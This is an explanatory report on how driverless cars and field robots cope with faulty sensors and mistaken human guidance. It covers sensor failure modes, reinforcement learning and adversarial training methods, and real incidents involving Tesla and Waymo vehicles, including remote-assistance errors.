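# Robustness to faulty sensors and bad human guidance in driverless cars and autonomous robots trained with human feedback

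## How do these machines sense, learn from people and take instructions?

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. *I Move Therefore I Learn* (2025) describes field robots as machines that walk or roll outdoors through places with little or no fixed structure. Both run the same loop many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, software estimates what is there, and a policy (the learned rule that turns observations into steering, braking or movement) produces the next action. People demonstrate, correct and rate behaviour during training, then answer the machine's requests and direct it during operation. Robustness here means that the machine still moves safely when a sensor or a person is wrong.

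### What the sensors measure and how they go wrong

A camera measures the light that falls on each pixel. Colour and texture let software read a traffic sign or tell a pedestrian from a post. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from cues such as apparent size. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026), in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, warn that these inferred distances can be wrong even when the software reports high confidence. Glare, darkness, fog and dirt degrade the image. LED traffic lights switch on and off rapidly, so a short exposure may catch one in its off phase and the signal will not appear in the image.

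Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from something 30 metres away. These measurements form a cloud of points with accurate positions but no colour. Rain, snow and fog absorb and scatter the pulses. Iqbal and colleagues report that in heavy rain or dense fog, the chance of detecting a distant object falls well below one half. Mud or droplets on the sensor's window produce false returns close to the car, and another vehicle's lidar can also add false points.

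Radar does the same job with radio waves. It measures distance and, from the shift in frequency, how fast an object is approaching or receding. It works well in the dark and in fog, but it resolves direction more coarsely than lidar. Radio waves also bounce off reflective surroundings and return by an indirect path, which produces "ghost targets", apparent obstacles where the road is empty.

The machine estimates its position with two more instruments, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Satellite systems such as GPS are accurate to two to five metres under open sky. Among tall buildings, reflected signals add errors of metres to tens of metres, and in a tunnel the signal disappears. Motion sensors fill the gaps by measuring acceleration and rotation 100 to 1,000 times a second, but their small constant errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too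 high, the estimated position is wrong by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

A sensor can also work perfectly but point in the wrong direction. Iqbal and colleagues calculate that if a camera and a lidar disagree by one degree about which way is forward, an object 100 metres away shifts sideways by 1.75 metres, enough for the software to match a pedestrian in the image with the wrong lidar points. Misalignment is harder to deal with than random noise, which standard filters average away, because the error is in the same direction every time.

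Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, embedded software, and combinations. They use "fault" more broadly than the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 does, so both fog and a cracked lens count. In this broad sense, a sensor fault is any output that misrepresents the world, including output caused by an attacker. Satellite receivers are vulnerable to spoofing, which means deliberately feeding a sensor false signals. Lidar can be attacked too, and *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites attacks that security researchers have published since 2019, including physical laser attacks.

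These causes can be hard to distinguish from inside the vehicle. In *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of 65 studies, Viktor (2026) notes that sparse lidar returns may come from a dark surface, a distant target, rain, a partly blocked window or failing hardware. The right response depends on the cause, but most public driving datasets record difficult weather without recording the sensor's condition.

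### How a policy learns to brake

Suppose a car's lidar registers a few points low on the road ahead, and the car can brake or carry on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how software can learn to make such choices through reinforcement learning. The software observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the consequence. Over many trials, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Imitation learning instead copies what an expert did in recorded examples.

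To choose between braking and carrying on, the software keeps a value estimate for each: a prediction of the total future reward that will follow. After every trial it nudges the estimate towards what happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets how far one trial moves the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In an invented example, the estimate is 3 for carrying on and 1 for braking, because braking delays the car. In a simulator, the car carries on, hits a stalled van and receives a reward of −100. The trial ends there, so there are no later rewards. With α at 0.1, the estimate for carrying on becomes 3 + 0.1 × (−100 − 3), or −7.3. The next time these readings appear, braking has the higher estimate, so the car brakes.

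The policy receives only sensor readings, and the same few points may come from a van's bumper or from spray. Suppose carrying on is worth 5 when the road is clear and −100 when it is not, and braking is worth 1 either way. If the points are a real object with probability *p*, carrying on is worth 5 − 105*p* on average, so braking is better once *p* exceeds about 4 per cent. A policy trained only on examples where such points came from solid objects will brake for every splash, while one trained mostly on examples from rain may drive into a van. Sensor faults thus lead the policy to choose an action that would be right in a different situation, whereas bad teaching distorts the values it assigns to actions.

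Writing a good reward function is also difficult. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) cites a 2023 finding that many of the reward functions in published driving research failed basic consistency checks. This difficulty is one reason researchers turned to human guidance.

### What people supply in training

Human feedback comes in three forms. The simplest is demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the machine learns to imitate them. In driving, researchers have used demonstrations to teach trajectory planning and left turns across oncoming traffic. For off-road robots, *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) combined demonstrations from people and from a route-planning program, then tested the robot on five courses totalling more than 1,500 metres.

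A correction is a human takeover that the machine learns from. Both the timing of the takeover and what the person does next carry information. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a study of driving software, uses both. It treats driving that leads to a takeover within six seconds as a bad example, and the human's driving afterwards as an example to copy. Among field robots, the system in *I Move Therefore I Learn* can classify a patch of ground as impassable, then revise that classification on the spot after someone guides it across. The operators on the off-road courses also took over when their robot headed for dangerous ground, but those takeovers were used to score the robot's performance rather than to train it.

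Giving ratings takes less effort, because the person only has to watch and judge. The rating is often a preference label, which marks one of two recorded behaviours as better. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work on lane changes that used pairs of short driving segments to train a reward model, a learned substitute for the hand-written reward. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) trained a policy to match human preferences for long-distance travel along sidewalks, a task similar to delivery, and ran it for about 17.8 kilometres in ten trials at dusk and at night.

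Many research systems are trained with human feedback, but it is much less clear how far this is true of cars on the road, because companies publish little about their training. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024, based on a 2023 paper, that few companies were ready to use reinforcement learning in production vehicles, though that may have changed since. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has released *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset in which people rated three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. A model earns the score of the best-rated path that it stays close to. These ratings are for measuring how well a model drives, so we can't tell from them whether Waymo's own cars learned from ratings.

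### Lasting errors and single errors

Mistakes that people make during training shape the policy and stay with it wherever it is used. According to Huang and colleagues, these mistakes commonly happen because some participants drive poorly and even experts get tired or distracted in long sessions. Training can then swing back and forth without settling, or produce a policy that drives worse than a set of fixed rules. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024) observe in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* that people also differ from one another. A learner that treats every teacher as equally skilled will therefore pick up the weaknesses of some.

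A small trial suggests how directly a robot picks up its teacher's style. In *DexDICE* (2026), one operator steered a wheeled robot around obstacles by joystick 114 times, with ten of them fast and possibly unsafe and ten slow and careful. A policy that learned only from the careful runs took more than twice as long to reach its goal. Two others kept up the expert's speed but frequently broke the safety limits. The study's own method, which learned from both styles and kept track of which was which, reached the goal every time without a violation. The trial involved only one operator and one robot, and because the fast runs were deliberate, it is better evidence about style than about mistakes.

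An error during operation affects one decision. When a remote worker gave a Waymo car wrong information and it passed a school bus with its stop sign out, the car's driving policy did not change. Such an error can still be serious, since one decision is enough to cause a collision. It can also affect later decisions if the system trains on it. *Improving While Deployed* learns from takeovers of cars already in use, and with this kind of training, a clumsy intervention can become part of a later policy.

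Deliberate deception is a different problem from honest error, both in training and in operation. A tired rater makes mistakes more or less regardless of their consequences. Someone who submits false ratings, or waves a car towards a hazard, can choose the case where a mistake does most harm, so a low average error rate is little reassurance. Checking the sender's identity is only a partial defence. Iqbal and colleagues note that cryptography can establish which vehicle sent a message to another, but the message can still be false.

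### Remote help, and the option to stop

The people who instruct driverless cars often sit far away, and the industry divides their work into remote assistance and remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) starts from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. Remote assistance means giving information or advice to a vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving means doing some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. In remote assistance, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the operator typically uses a mouse and keyboard to place waypoints, and the vehicle still does the driving.

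Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance rather than remote driving. Staff respond to requests from the car, whose software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. However, The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that some staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, although Waymo said this had never happened outside training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven American companies covered in that report refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a car receives a wrong answer.

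A vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping can cause other problems, and many of the incidents in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) ended only after police, fire or medical crews contacted remote staff or disabled the self-driving system by hand.

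In an invented case that later sections return to, a driverless car has stopped behind a lorry that blocks its lane. There is room to pass, but the lidar registers a few points just above the road in the gap. Low sun has washed out the front camera, and the radar shows nothing. The points could come from debris, spray, a stray pulse from another car's lidar, or someone aiming a laser at the sensor. The car requests help, and an operator looks at the video and answers "go".

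If the points are an object, the car will hit it by following the operator's advice, but if there is no object, refusing leaves the car blocking the street. The operator's answer may also be less reliable than it seems, because the video comes from the same sun-blinded camera.

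## What has gone wrong on real roads?

Both errors in that invented case, a sun-blinded camera and a wrong answer from a remote worker, have happened on public roads in the United States. US records also describe a car that stopped obeying a police officer once traffic hid the officer from view, and five collisions while remote staff were driving. These cases show that vehicles in service encounter both faulty sensing and human error. They can't be used to evaluate training methods, because nobody replayed the same scene with a differently trained vehicle, or to calculate error rates, because the number of human inputs is undisclosed.

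### Cameras that could not see the road

The largest investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires a driver to supervise it and take over when necessary. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, the number of crashes had grown to nine, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

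FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver in time to take over. This matters because the software may detect no vehicle ahead either when the road is empty or when a camera is blinded. A car with radar can compare the image with a second measurement, but a car with only cameras has to determine from the images themselves whether they are reliable.

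In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact. A car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres every second, so a warning in the last second is little use even to an attentive driver. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

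The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had had it installed. This is the manufacturer's own judgement after the event, and the update might not have prevented even those three.

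On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains. NHTSA was concerned about both the original detector and the updated one, although it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents. The count of nine may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently.

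The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked how often Tesla's detector for poor camera visibility was right, how often it missed poor visibility or raised a false alarm, and what threshold triggers it. A lower threshold catches more glare but produces more false alarms, so the agency also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the detector miss more cases.

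Even a correct detection helps only if the driver notices the warning. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any safety testing behind the change. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train and test the detector. Those numbers would help show whether the detector was trained on too few examples of the conditions it missed, although they would not prove that more examples would have prevented the crashes.

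Tesla said in April 2025 that another remedy, a capability it calls "direct photon-counting", eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the software versions that use the capability. Even if it works as described, it may help little in fog or dust, which can stop light from an object reaching the camera.

Sensing failed first in these crashes, and the system meant to detect the failure did not do so in time. The drivers' share of the fault is less clear. They were responsible for supervising the car, but NHTSA wrote that they may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were expected to intervene. The agency also asked Tesla to account for public statements about FSD, including one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it can operate "in all conditions". A driver who believed that would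 have had less reason to watch for glare.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, Texas, a driverless car stopped correctly for a school bus that was loading students, then passed it after a person gave the car a reason to go. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

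At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped. The road had two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

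An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to its remote assistance service. While it waited, another car passed in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed in total, and there was no crash.

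The agent made the clearest error. The preliminary account does not point to a sensing failure, since the Waymo had stopped and sent the agent the right question. However, the NTSB has not determined a probable cause or explained why the agent answered as they did. The agent may have misread the video, or the video may not have shown the lights clearly. The surrounding traffic would also have been a poor guide, because four drivers had already ignored the bus by the time the agent replied.

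Waymo says its software can reject advice, but here the car switched from a safe action to an illegal one after an agent's one-word answer. Whether one answer should be enough depends on the software's confidence beforehand and how often agents make mistakes.

The NTSB has not published the real figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose cars send this question from 1,000 stops, and the bus has active signals at 900 of them. If agents are right 99 per cent of the time, they will wrongly answer "No" at nine of those 900 stops and correctly answer "No" at 99 of the other 100. Nine of the 108 "No" answers, or one in twelve, would therefore send a car past a bus with its signals on. Even when agents are almost always right, a "No" can be a weak basis for moving if the car already has good reason to stay stopped.

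Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses before this agent's mistake. In December 2025 the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again while the bus's signals were still on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) treats this as a defect in the driving system and does not attribute it to remote staff.

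On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said every affected car had received it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Remote assistance is supposed to be the safeguard if the software is unreliable around school buses, but on 12 January it made things worse.

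### An officer's signal that did not last

A crash on 8 May 2026 involved the opposite mistake, in which a Waymo stopped following a correct instruction. The crash led to recall 26E087, which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 19 November for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, alongside a separate recall over closed freeway lanes.

A police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop, and it stopped at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian report on the filing. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The Waymo moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

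The car mishandled the officer's instruction after traffic blocked its view of the officer, which also happens to human drivers many times a day. The instruction was right, the car had recognised it, and, as far as these accounts show, no sensor was faulty.

A policy that chose each action only from the latest sensor readings would behave this way, stopping while the officer was in view and going once the officer was hidden and the road appeared empty. To avoid this, the software has to remember the instruction and follow it until something cancels it. The published accounts do not establish whether Waymo's software had no such memory, discarded the instruction too soon, or let the apparently clear road override it.

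A car that remembers an officer's instruction must also decide when it no longer applies. A wave forward clearly ends the instruction, but the officer may also walk away without signalling. A car that held every order indefinitely could then block the intersection, while one that dropped the order after a few seconds could repeat the May crash whenever a long lorry went by.

The blocked view also made the officer's instruction more useful, because an officer standing in the intersection may have been able to see the vehicle behind the obstruction, which the car's sensors could not detect. A police signal is often most useful when it conflicts with the car's sensor readings.

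The car in this case gave too little weight to a person's signal, whereas the one in Austin gave too much to a person's word. Making every Waymo follow human instructions more readily might have prevented the May crash, but it would not stop a car from acting on a wrong answer. Making them follow instructions less readily might reduce that risk, but cars would then be more likely to ignore correct signals. The software needs to judge each instruction by who gave it, what that person could see, and what happens if it is wrong.

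Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said the update would improve how its cars handle intersections where people direct traffic. No published test yet shows how well the updated cars remember a signal when they lose sight of the officer.

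### Remote drivers in tight spaces

Tesla has reported to NHTSA five collisions that happened while remote staff were driving its robotaxis. In the Austin school bus case, remote staff only advised the vehicle.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
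| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that the first two happened with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers. In July, the monitor asked for help because the car would not proceed. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into the fence.

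In Houston, the car needed help to leave a residential dead end. After the remote intervention began, it ended up on a grassy slope, and the operator hit the stump while trying to free it, according to 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), a Chinese summary of the crash report. Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (2026) describes the two August collisions. The Dallas car had stopped between a concrete mixer lorry and the SUV, and the Austin car was passing between a utility pole and the dumpster. The Houston, Dallas and August Austin crashes caused only property damage.

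In late November, Motorhead (2026) reviewed the latest NHTSA data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* and still counted five crashes involving remote driving, out of 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported by then. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the remote operator took over.

The immediate failure in these cases was in the human driving, but the reports do not establish its cause. Video delay is one possibility. At 9 mph a car moves two metres in half a second, so an operator watching slightly old pictures could easily hit a barricade. At 0.4 mph it moves only nine centimetres in that time, so in Dallas it seems more likely that the operator misjudged the gap or had a poor camera view of the side of the car. A poor view would make the crash partly a sensing failure.

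It is also unclear what the cars' own software was doing. Tesla told NHTSA in all five reports that its automated driving system was "verified engaged", but its written accounts describe a person driving remotely. That leaves open whether the software could have detected the fence or the SUV, and whether it was allowed to brake against the operator's command. If it was allowed to, the vehicle also failed to handle the operator's mistake.

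### What the crash reports leave out

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. But companies file these reports only when there is a crash, so a takeover that ends safely never appears in them. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* noted that Tesla does not disclose the total number of takeovers. The five collisions could therefore be out of 500 takeovers, a rate of one in 100, or out of 50,000, a rate of one in 10,000.

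Even the true rate could mislead, because remote drivers tend to take over when the software is already stuck, often in a narrow space. They would probably hit more things than the software even if they drove equally well. The low speeds are also typical of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. Across all 43 of the company's reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

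The count of five could also be too low. Motorhead found that in two of the reports, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the field for who was driving. The operator appears only in the written accounts, which Tesla kept confidential until May 2026. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, cautions that reports may be incomplete or unverified. NHTSA does not adjust the totals for fleet size or distance driven, so it says they cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers.

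Comparisons between Tesla and Waymo are especially misleading. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another American robotaxi company. This is unsurprising for Waymo, whose remote staff normally only give advice. Their mistakes are also harder to find in crash data, since a wrong answer can lead to a dangerous manoeuvre without a collision. In the Austin case, nobody hit anything, and the wrong answer might have left no public trace if the school bus had not carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms.

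## How does training on disturbed sensor readings help?

Simulators usually give a driving policy exact distances and speeds, but on a real road, glare, rain or a misaligned lidar can make those readings wrong. A policy trained only on accurate readings hasn't learned to handle such errors, so researchers add errors to some of the readings during training. The simulator still uses the true positions of objects to compute the car's motion and reward, so the policy learns which actions work even when its readings are slightly off.

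### Random errors and chosen errors

The simplest method adds random noise. At each step the simulator draws an error, perhaps a metre either way, and adds it to the distance the policy receives. The learning rule stays the same, but the value estimate for a reading becomes an average over all the true situations that could have produced it. If the true distance is sometimes 20 metres when the reading is 21, and braking at 20 is too late, the estimated value of carrying on at a reading of 21 falls.

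Reinforcement learning already has an advantage over imitation here, because the learner makes its own mistakes and practises recovering from them. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) randomly disturbed the first second of a simulated car's path. The share of scenes completed without a crash or other serious failure fell from 85 to 35 per cent for an imitation policy, but only from 97 to 95 per cent for a reinforcement learning policy. The test displaced the car and left its readings accurate, but it is still relevant to faulty sensors because a car that misjudges a distance also ends up in the wrong place.

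Random noise rarely produces the most harmful combination of errors. Suppose a policy decides how hard to brake by adding up *n* readings, each of which can be wrong by ε. If each error is randomly positive or negative, most cancel out, and the total typically moves by ε√*n*. If someone chooses the errors to all push the same way, the total moves by ε*n*, which is √*n* times as far. That is about five times as far for 26 readings and 1,000 times for a million-pixel image. Real policies are more complicated than a sum but have a similar weakness.

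In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of random and deliberately chosen sensor errors on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. They trained it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It scored 3,168 with true readings and 2,915 with random errors, but only 733 under an attack that used errors within the same size limit. Testing it only with random noise would have suggested that sensor errors had little effect.

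In adversarial training, a second program, the adversary, uses the policy's internal weights to work out how to shift each reading to do the most harm. It makes a small shift, recalculates and repeats, staying within a set limit. But adding these errors to otherwise ordinary training can make the policy worse. When the adversary disturbed half of Hopper's training steps, the robot's score with true readings fell to 174, and when it disturbed all of them, the score fell to 6. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, suggest a possible reason in their work on a different kind of disturbance: a policy that fails constantly may earn no reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

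### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues set out the problem formally as a state-adversarial decision process. The world is in a true state *s*. The adversary replaces it with a false reading *r* from a set B(*s*), which contains every reading that the error limit allows in that state. The policy π sees only *r* and chooses action *a* with probability π(*a* | *r*). The world then moves on from *s*, because a false reading doesn't move the van. The value of a policy is the total future reward that it collects if the adversary always makes the worst choice:

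V(*s*) = the minimum, over all *r* in B(*s*), of Σₐ π(*a* | *r*) × [reward for *a* in *s* + γ × V(next state)]

The policy's probabilities depend on *r*, but the rewards and the next state depend on *s*. For any fixed policy, a computer can find V by starting with a guess and applying this equation repeatedly until its values settle.

Finding the best policy is harder, and there may not be one. In the earlier example of a few lidar points on the road, carrying on was worth 5 if the road was clear and −100 if it was not, and braking was worth 1 either way. Suppose the adversary can add or erase those points. If the policy is to brake only when points appear, the adversary can erase them when there is a real object, so the car carries on and gets −100, and add them when the road is clear, so the car brakes and gets 1. Always braking gets 1 in both situations, while always carrying on gets 5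 on a clear road and −100 otherwise. No policy is best in both situations, so someone has to decide how much a needless stop matters compared with a crash.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this can happen in general. They also proved that a policy that chooses partly at random can beat every policy that always gives the same response to a reading, which is never true when readings are reliable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), some of the same researchers noted that the 2020 paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving the process, and proposed training the policy and a learned adversary in turns.

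### Penalising changes of action

The 2020 paper instead added a penalty to ordinary training. For a policy that outputs a single action, such as an acceleration, training maximises

total reward − κ × Σₛ [the largest value, over all *r* in B(*s*), of |π(*s*) − π(*r*)|]

Here π(*s*) is the action the policy takes on a true reading *s*, π(*r*) is the action it takes on a false reading *r*, and κ is the weight of the penalty. At each state, the program searches B(*s*) for the reading that changes the action most, then adjusts the policy to make that change smaller.

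The penalty is based on a proof that the adversary can lower a policy's value by at most α times the largest change it can cause in the policy's action probabilities. The constant α is 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward for one step. If γ is 0.99, as in the driving experiments below, α is about 19,800 times that reward. But a policy's value can't fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1 per cent. The proof is a good reason to try the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee safety in practice.

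In experiments, the penalty greatly improved performance under attack. One penalised Hopper policy scored 3,704 with true readings. Under the strongest attack it lost two thirds of that score, falling to 1,224, compared with 733 for the ordinary policy. On a simulated humanoid, a more complex robot, the penalty raised the score under attack from 884 to 6,074 and the score with true readings from 5,271 to 6,624, so robustness does not always reduce normal performance.

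The penalty makes actions consistent but not necessarily correct. A car that never brakes incurs no penalty, and it learns to brake only from the reward. If κ is too high, the policy may respond to a few low lidar points as it would to an empty road, because the two readings are so similar.

### What caution costs when the sensors are sound

A car travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, approaches a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s², and its brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the decision to brake. It covers 1.5 metres during the delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 20.25 metres to stop.

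Now suppose that range readings can be up to 2 metres too long. A reading of 20.25 metres could mean that the obstacle is only 18.25 metres away, and a car that started braking at that reading would hit it at 4.9 m/s. To be safe in the worst case, the car has to brake when the reading is 22.25 metres. If the sensor is accurate, the car then stops 2 metres earlier than it needed to.

That makes almost no difference at a single stop, but caution also limits speed. Suppose that in thick fog the sensor first detects obstacles at a reading of 20.25 metres. A car that treats the reading as exact can drive at 15 m/s. If the reading may be 2 metres too long, the car has to be able to stop within 18.25 metres, which limits it to 14.2 m/s, about 5 per cent slower. If the reading may be 10 metres too long, the limit is 10.5 m/s, or 30 per cent slower. The lower limit applies all the time, even if the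 sensor is never wrong.

If training used random noise instead, and the 2-metre error happened once in a million stops, the error would barely affect the average reward, so the policy would brake later and occasionally crash. Training against an adversary accounts for any possible error, however rare. This makes sense for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the moment, but it can be wasteful for accidental errors.

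### Driving against an adversary

Early robust driving research combined adversarial training with fixed safety rules. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) describes a policy trained in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy received 15 numbers about its own car and nearby vehicles, and could change lanes, accelerate, slow down or continue. An adversary disturbed those numbers, while a "safety mask" blocked risky actions. The mask used a more elaborate version of the braking calculation above and ruled out accelerating when the vehicle ahead was too close.

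The policy had no collisions in any of the highway tests, with or without attacks. In normal traffic, attacks raised the number of collisions by 583 per cent for PPO, but by only 6 per cent for an earlier adversarially trained method that had no mask. This suggests that adversarial training provided most of the protection against attacks, and that the mask prevented many of the remaining crashes. However, the mask depends on accurate distance readings. It rules out slowing down when the vehicle behind is too close, so a false reading from behind could stop the policy from braking.

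He and colleagues also tried their policies on a small real vehicle in an empty 8-by-8-metre laboratory space. Halfway through each run, software began altering the readings the policy received. All five versions of the new policy kept going straight, whereas four of the five PPO versions turned. The test showed that the policy could run on a real vehicle despite altered readings, but there were no obstacles, and nobody interfered with the sensors themselves.

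Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that many adversaries had the wrong goal. In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains whatever the driver loses, so it may learn to make the car slow or uncomfortable rather than making it crash. Their method, IGCARL, uses a general-sum game, in which the two sides have separate goals. The car earns reward for speed and is penalized for crashing, while the adversary earns reward only when the car crashes. The adversary can also plan several steps ahead, so it may nudge the car into a bad position before causing the final error.

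At each step, the adversary selects a target acceleration for the car, then searches for a disturbance within the limit ε that will produce it. No input number can change by more than ε. If 200 metres were scaled to equal 1, for example, an ε of 0.05 would allow an error of 10 metres. Training also places two constraints on the driving policy. Its actions on true readings must have a low estimated risk of collision, and its actions on disturbed readings must stay close to its actions on true ones. The second constraint has the same purpose as Zhang and colleagues' penalty, but its weight rises automatically when the policy breaks the constraint.

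Fan and colleagues tested the method in SUMO on one manoeuvre, a left turn across oncoming traffic without a protected turn signal. The policy controlled only the car's acceleration, based on the car's speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. The table compares IGCARL with three other methods: PPO; SAC_Lag, which limits risk in training but has no adversary; and DARRL, an earlier adversarial method by He, Huang and Lv.

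| Method | Success, no attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Average speed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 13.05 m/s |
| SAC_Lag | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 13.12 m/s |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% | 12.78 m/s |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% | 12.57 m/s |

IGCARL's advantage is clear under the stronger attacks. The paper's reported improvement of "at least 27.9%" is relative to DARRL's success rate, and at ε = 0.05 the difference is 19 percentage points. Under the weakest attack, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and SAC_Lag. With no attack, it drove only about 4 per cent slower than SAC_Lag.

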